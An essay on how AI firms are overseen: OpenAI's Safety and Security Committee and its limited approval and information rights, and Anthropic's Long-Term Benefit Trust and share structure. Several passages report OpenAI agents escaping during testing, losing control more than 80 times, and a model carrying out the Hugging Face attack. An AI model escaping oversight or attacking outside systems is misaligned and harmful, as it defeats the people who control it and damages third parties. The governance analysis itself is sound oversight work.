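OpenAI formed the committee in 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it until he left it that year, so for a time he helped oversee his own management. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a resolution that OpenAI has not published. The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the other three members also sat on OpenAI's board.

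In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with little to do. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have spent its money on health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 under pressure from both attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

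In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the revised plan. Delaware followed the next day with very similar conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and only it can appoint the company's directors.

The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. He cannot veto the change, so he would have to persuade a court that it broke the agreement. The committee is still much better protected than Google's advisory council or Axon's ethics board was.

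### What the memorandum provides

Investors can't vote out the committee's chair, Kolter, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit and he isn't a director of the company. Shareholders with two thirds of the votes can remove company directors, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares at the restructuring. If each share carried one vote, holders of about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have had to agree to remove a director without the nonprofit's support.

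The memorandum requires the chair to stay off the company's board, but it names Kolter only as the first chair. His fellow directors at the nonprofit could presumably replace him with someone more agreeable without breaking the agreement.

The committee's right to approve the company's actions on safety and security comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. It is meant to match the arrangement before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contract either, so the public doesn't know which actions need approval. The attorney general knows because OpenAI had to send him a copy.

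The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, the capability levels at which extra safeguards become necessary. Managers therefore can't secure a release just by showing that the model passed a test. If the committee thinks the team rushed the testing, it can hold the model back until someone repeats the work. This power is slightly broader than a veto because the committee can also set conditions for approval. But the company can drop the release instead of adding the safeguard, and the committee can't order it to train a different model or hire more testers.

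It is less clear what the committee can do about a model that OpenAI does not intend to release, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so its approval right may extend to dangerous tests, depending on the wording of the unpublished contract.

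On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director who approved a risky release because a rival was about to launch something similar would have to explain how releasing it then benefited humanity. It is hard to decide which issues count as safety and security issues. A launch date, for example, is a commercial decision that also affects how much time there is for testing. Kolter takes a broad view, and told O'Brien that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

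Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, without a vote. The memorandum lacks the exception for legal advice that is common in observer agreements. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This access is useful if managers keep the directors informed, but it won't alert him to a product that managers haven't told the directors about. Helen Toner says the directors learned of ChatGPT from social media.

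The nonprofit can also claim staff, research and the use of OpenAI's models from the company, free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Few monitors have such a strong claim on the company they watch. A committee could use it to borrow engineers to repeat a safety test, though those engineers would still have to consider their careers at the company.

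The table sets the committee's known powers against the seven that an overseer can have.

| Power | What the memorandum gives the committee |
|---|---|
| See documents | The chair gets the company directors' papers |
| Question staff | The nonprofit can ask for access to company employees |
| Report privately | It is part of the nonprofit's board, but the regular meetings with the attorney general are for another committee |
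| Publish | No stated right |
| Withhold approval | Yes, on safety and security |
| Appoint and remove | No, though the nonprofit's full board can appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Decide | No |

The committee therefore has more power than a monitoring board but lacks operational control. It is weakest on public disclosure. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

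### From the advisory group to the committee

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group makes a recommendation to Altman or his designee, who decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can then let the decision stand, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or stop the release.

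The committee sees the end of a long process that managers control. By then, other people have chosen the tests, written up the results and perhaps told customers when to expect the model. The committee also depends on the teams below it working well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

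OpenAI's written rules did not fully cover the case of Astra, its flagship model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never put a model at this level before.

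The framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and had planned to add these safeguards before any model reached that level. The advisory group therefore had to judge Astra's safeguards without a written standard for what was enough. A monitoring board that checked whether managers had followed the framework would have had little to compare their conduct with. The committee was in a better position because its power to stop a release doesn't depend on the framework's thresholds. It is unclear whether the committee used that power on Astra.

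OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. It is uncertain whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite. On 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the same chain of decisions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day earlier, describes some newer practices. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Reviewing models before internal use is an improvement, since the July attack began in a test. But the company's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If a model passed these reviews without either body seeing it, nobody could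 show from this wording that a manager had broken a promise.

OpenAI has a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Breaches can bring penalties in California. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It applies mostly to models in use outside the company, and it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. Managers could therefore follow the Frontier Governance Framework while ignoring a promise in the Preparedness Framework. A regulator might have no case against them, but the committee could still refuse to approve the release.

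### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information before a final review, which also delayed the model. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, he added that nobody had pushed back.

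Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee works, and OpenAI was a defendant. But he was under oath, and his claim of two formal requests is specific enough that other people at the company could contradict it. His testimony shows that the committee is more than what Xiao calls an honoured guest.

Two delays are hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed, how long the delays lasted and what the company changed in the meantime. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's judgement, or because it asked only for delays that barely inconvenienced them. Even this limited information came out only through a lawsuit by one of OpenAI's founders.

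The delays caused by questions matter more for the design of a monitoring board. Any monitor can ask a question, but managers may go ahead while it waits for the answer. Axon announced its drones even though its ethics board had begged to be consulted. OpenAI's managers have a reason to answer Kolter before going ahead, because the committee can refuse to approve the model. The approval right seems to make the committee's requests for information more effective, which is a fair argument against relying on access rights alone.

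But the committee has this advantage only when managers want its approval for something. When OpenAI's agents set off a security alert in June 2026, there was no release for the committee to hold up. If managers believed they could restart the evaluation without its consent, they had no more reason to tell it about the alert than to tell a monitor with no power. Overseers with an approval right over releases may therefore learn a good deal about finished products but much less about what happens in the laboratory.

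### What critics could not see

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's commitments one by one. It described Kolter's testimony as encouraging and listed the power to halt releases among the commitments OpenAI was keeping. Its five writers oppose the restructuring. Two work for Encode, an AI policy group, and OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin, during the Musk case. However, most of their complaints concern matters OpenAI could clarify by publishing a few pages.

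Their main worry was that the committee lacked staff. All its members are part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run its own operations, and it still had no chief executive in early September.

At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so he may still think the nonprofit has an oversight role, but this is an odd way for the chair of a supervising body to describe that body.

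If the committee is short of staff, the company may not be at fault. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs, so it could have demanded a team of investigators and got one. The committee may also be borrowing company employees without announcing it, which would give it more capacity than outsiders can see, but those employees would be checking on their own managers.

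The nonprofit's board may not press the company very hard, because nearly all of its directors also help run the company. In early September, all ten except Kolter sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's firm, for example, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July lead companies that are OpenAI customers. The company's board itself decides whether a director with such a tie counts as independent.

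Directors with two roles take a yearly course on their separate duties, taught partly by the company's chief compliance officer. The training can help a director who confuses the two roles, but it does little for one who approves a model's launch budget as a member of the company's board and then reviews that model's safety. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

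The nonprofit also has money at stake. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant for more, which pays out if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would make the committee favour speed. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 17 per cent a year, and delaying one model by a month would rarely determine whether the company reaches that target. The money would go to the nonprofit, not to its directors. The warrant is probably a smaller problem than the directors' own business ties, though it could matter if the committee considered a pause of several years.

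The most serious gap is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack, or whether it had any say in restarting the evaluations in July. OpenAI announced after the attack that the committee would oversee its investigation. This is sensible if managers had not informed the committee. But if the committee had reviewed the company's testing practices and found them acceptable, it is now overseeing an inquiry into its own judgement. A monitoring board would have avoided this conflict because it does not approve anything.

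A safety committee may need to work in private, and a quiet committee may still be busy. Nobody outside had known of the two delays Kolter testified about, for example. But the committee could keep a model's weaknesses confidential and still publish how many people work for it, how often it meets and what the 2024 resolution allows it to do. DeepMind's reviewers published this kind of information about themselves every year.

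### Christiano joins the board

Later in September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations there. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

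OpenAI promised to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and his arrival appears to meet that promise. However, the California text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on the company's board.

A day after joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce this risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. It would be hard to call him an ally of the managers, even though he joined long after Altman became chief executive.

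He knows how such models fail and which questions a safety report leaves unanswered, which is very useful on a committee that has to judge other people's tests. But like other directors on the committee, he also has another job. If nobody else has joined or left since November 2025, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. If it decides by majority, those three can outvote Kolter and Christiano. The two could still ask questions the others would rather avoid, provided the committee's rules let a single member demand an answer, as the rules for Japan's statutory auditors do.

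Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't yet pass this test. The company's first annual public report on its mission, due about a year after the restructuring, was a chance to change that. OpenAI had not published it by early September, when Not For Private Gain listed what it should contain, including the committee's resources, the times it had delayed a model, and how managers had told it about incidents. But the memorandum requires the report only to show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with a report on medical research that doesn't mention the committee.

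### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of how it delays releases when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the delay.

The committee may have refused its approval. Altman may instead have decided on his own after reading the test results, or he may have expected a refusal and withheld the model without asking the committee. Outsiders could not distinguish these three cases. In the third, the approval right would have worked without the committee using it, so counting formal delays can understate the committee's influence. But the count can't establish unrecorded influence either. A dated record showing who decided to withhold the model, and whether the committee had seen the results by then, would settle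 most of the question.

A court may establish some of the other missing facts. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The defendants include the nonprofit as well as the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The claims are for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging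 Face hack*).

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties look small for a company of this size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so each would owe $200,000 for 80 incidents if a court counted each incident as one violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

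Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents. The memorandum entitles him to quarterly meetings with the company's senior people and to timely information about its operations. If an attorney general with those rights and a subpoena can't get full answers, Kolter and Christiano may be having trouble too. Because the nonprofit is a defendant, the state will probably ask for the committee's papers, which should show how many of the 80 incidents its members had heard about, and when.

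## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove directors, but they cannot stop a release and do not run any part of the business. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can hold back a model but cannot choose the company's directors. Anthropic's trustees hold a single share, which pays no dividend, and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has published much more about how the trustees vote than about what information they receive.

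### The designers' case

In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who had no part in it. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with an AI company. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grow, and it thinks AI may create larger ones than ever before.

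Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a director who put safety first might act lawfully and still lose her seat. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, "a different kind of stockholder" with no financial stake in the company, which would eventually elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and leave daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone. They could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had more incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks than to be first to market.

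*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the structure they helped design as the company's outside lawyers. They write that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, so the trust had to be acceptable to investors. This explains several features that would be odd in a body meant only to monitor managers. The trustees' power grew in stages, beginning with one director out of five. Shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. A large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong.

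When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer presumably reassured investors, but it was less reassuring for anyone who wanted a check on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

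### Who votes on what

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
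|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's class |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its own class of directors |

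Inside Founder LLC, each founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to cast the 50.1 per cent, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders, who may include his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their special share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also had more than 240 million Class A shares in September, including some options, and can vote those separately.

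If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders' special share loses its power after a further 450 days. The trust would keep its rights. The board would then split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. This would make it harder for outside investors to take over.

The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, but the trust may not be able to fill a majority of the seats on its own. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of an Associated Press story, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The article adds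 that the founders are expected to control this committee. If that is right, the trust can be sure of only three seats, one short of a majority. The wording of the prospectus allows for such an exception, since it states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust was meant to keep the board independent, but the exemption it creates lets her help choose directors.

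### If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive

Suppose the trustees hear that the chief executive told the directors a model had passed a safety test that it had failed. They would first need to find out whether this was true. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit.

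Directors have a stronger right than the trustees, because Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role. The company could hardly claim that sending the trustees one test log was too much work, but the trustees must know the log exists to ask for it. The lawyers' account does not mention a right to interview staff privately or search the company's systems.

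The trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the charter that applied before the listing included among these the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice would help the trustees oppose a sale of the company, but it would not help them discover a lie by managers, because it relies on managers to disclose their plans.

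Even if the log showed that the chief executive had lied, the trustees could not dismiss him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's authority works only through its choice of directors. Under Delaware's default rule, dismissal at a meeting of all seven directors takes four votes. The trust could replace any of its three directors who refused to vote for dismissal. The other shareholders elect three more, and before the listing two of those were the Amodeis. If those three backed him, the seventh director would decide, and the trustees could lose without anyone breaking the rules. They could not replace the seventh director without the consent of a committee that includes the chief executive's sister.

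An empty seat also weakens the trust. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it appointed, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. For at least four months, the trust's appointees held three of the board's six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but perhaps not in a vote on whether to release a model.

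The trustees could probably remove a director quickly, since the sole holder of a class of shares can ordinarily do this by signing a written consent. Finding a good replacement takes much longer. Kreps's seat stayed empty for longer than the usual gap between major model releases.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 design provided three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its facts, reports in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that one route had a threshold of 85 per cent of the voting power from late 2025. This threshold required broad agreement among investors.

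The listing brought in new kinds of voters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. According to the prospectus cover, employee shares vote only on certain limited matters, which it does not list. A vote on the trust's future would fit that description, but the cover does not confirm it. His reading is plausible and resembles the old failsafe, but the exact majority required matters a great deal, because a simple majority of employees would be far easier to win than three quarters.

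If he is right, the founders cannot abolish the trust on their own, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help them. OpenAI is a less reassuring precedent, because its staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees could vote as well as threaten to leave, and they would be choosing between executives they worked for and trustees most of them had never met.

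Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that an employee who goes to work for a rival forfeits the special voting stock. This sensibly keeps competitors' staff out of Anthropic's affairs, but it also takes votes from some of the people most likely to have quarrelled with the managers, such as a researcher who left in protest to join a rival.

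### The choice of trustees

Critics have objected that the company picked its own overseers. Anthropic's board did choose the original five, after a search that took a year:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee
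- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee, so this objection is now much weaker. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended at the same time, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October, five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). The other current trustee is Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

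The trustees elect their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive has no veto, but a trustee who had challenged him during the year would know that his opinion counted in the election. Trustees serve one-year terms, so this issue comes up every year. The lawyers defend the short terms as a way for trustees to keep reviewing one another's work. A single term of several years would be safer for a body that may have to confront managers.

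Unfilled seats have been a problem for the trust as well as the board, partly because a small group is easier to capture. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that Bernanke joined three other trustees. Just before he arrived, two people could have chosen directors for a company that investors had valued at $965 billion, if the trustees decided by majority.

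None of the current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier models. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. This would be a serious weakness if the trustees had to judge whether a model was dangerous. It matters less when they have to check whether an executive told the truth, which a former judge may do better than an alignment researcher.

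### The charge that the trust was powerless

For several years, outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that it had none. Shareholders could change the trust against the trustees' wishes, and outsiders did not know how large a majority they needed. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trustees chose directors.

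The listing partly addressed this criticism. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the prospectus, so lawyers and journalists can now examine the rules. The share classes also make it harder for large technology companies to vote to remove the trust, because Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

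If Mowshowitz is right, shareholders can still overrule the trustees under the arrangements described in the prospectus, but the founders and their staff now have the best chance of doing so. Two of the founders run the company, so a monitor would need to check them. To an investor, founders who have pledged most of their wealth to charity may seem better guardians of the company's mission than Google or Amazon, but an outside investor with a large vote might at least have been willing to act on evidence that a manager had lied.

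### Will the structure withstand profit?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that governance structures like this one can withstand pressure to make a profit. Anthropic's answer is to keep financial interests away from decision-makers. The trustees gain nothing if the share price rises. The founders have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises this for giving shareholders no voice in how the company is run.

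But investors can press a company for profit without voting. Under the contracts Rijo describes, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Even a trustee who owns no shares can see that a long pause might leave the company unable to pay its bills. Since the trust's purpose includes shareholders' financial interests, she could conclude in good faith that the release should go ahead.

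Competition has a similar effect. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That position may be reasonable, and it does not show that managers are behaving badly, but it suggests that Tallarita is right about the largest decisions, where no choice of directors can remove the commercial pressure.

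Checking conduct costs less than pausing development, so profit should be less of an obstacle to it. Finding out whether a safety test took place, for example, costs almost nothing. Profit becomes a problem afterwards, when the trustees must decide whether to act against an executive who misled the directors but whom investors, lenders and staff all consider essential.

The trust's record does not show how it would decide. It has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 (Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025)), but there is no publicly known case of it removing one against the company's wishes. An outsider cannot tell from this record whether the trustees never needed to, settled problems with a private word, or never looked for problems.

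### Choosing directors without watching managers

The trustees' best source of information is probably the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan and, as loops infers by elimination, Liddell, which gives both a reason to take the trustees' questions seriously. Narasimhan also comes from an industry where independent committees routinely monitor clinical trials.

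The appointment power gives the trustees some influence over these directors but much less over the managers, who know what happened. News of a failed test would have to pass from an engineer to a manager, then to a director with a demanding job elsewhere, and then to the trustees. It could stop at any point, even if nobody lied. Managers can deceive even Germany's supervisory boards, which appoint them, as happened at Wirecard.

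The trust may have a more direct way to check managers through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for testing and safeguarding its models. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, though the blog is a weak source for such an important claim. If the claim is correct, this right is more useful for monitoring than any of the trust's votes, because the reviewers could work from the company's evidence. For example, METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. If the trustees had commissioned that comparison, they could have asked the directors before publication why the public version sounded more certain. It is unclear what part, if any, the trust played when Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026.

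The trust publishes little about its own work. The trustees contribute about two pages of commentary at the end of Anthropic's own *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), whereas Britain's prison monitors publish a separate report. The trustees could, without revealing secrets, publish how often they asked the company for information, how often it refused, and how long it took to answer.

The power to appoint directors is a poor substitute for monitoring, because trustees who do not know that a manager has lied have no reason to replace anyone. The trustees may be able to monitor managers better without changing the trust, because the agreement that Morley and colleagues describe covers resources as well as information. They could ask Anthropic for a small staff of investigators, a copy of every internal audit report, and the embedded evaluators' drafts before the company redacts them. If the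 managers refused and the directors supported them, the trustees would have a documented reason to replace the directors they appoint.
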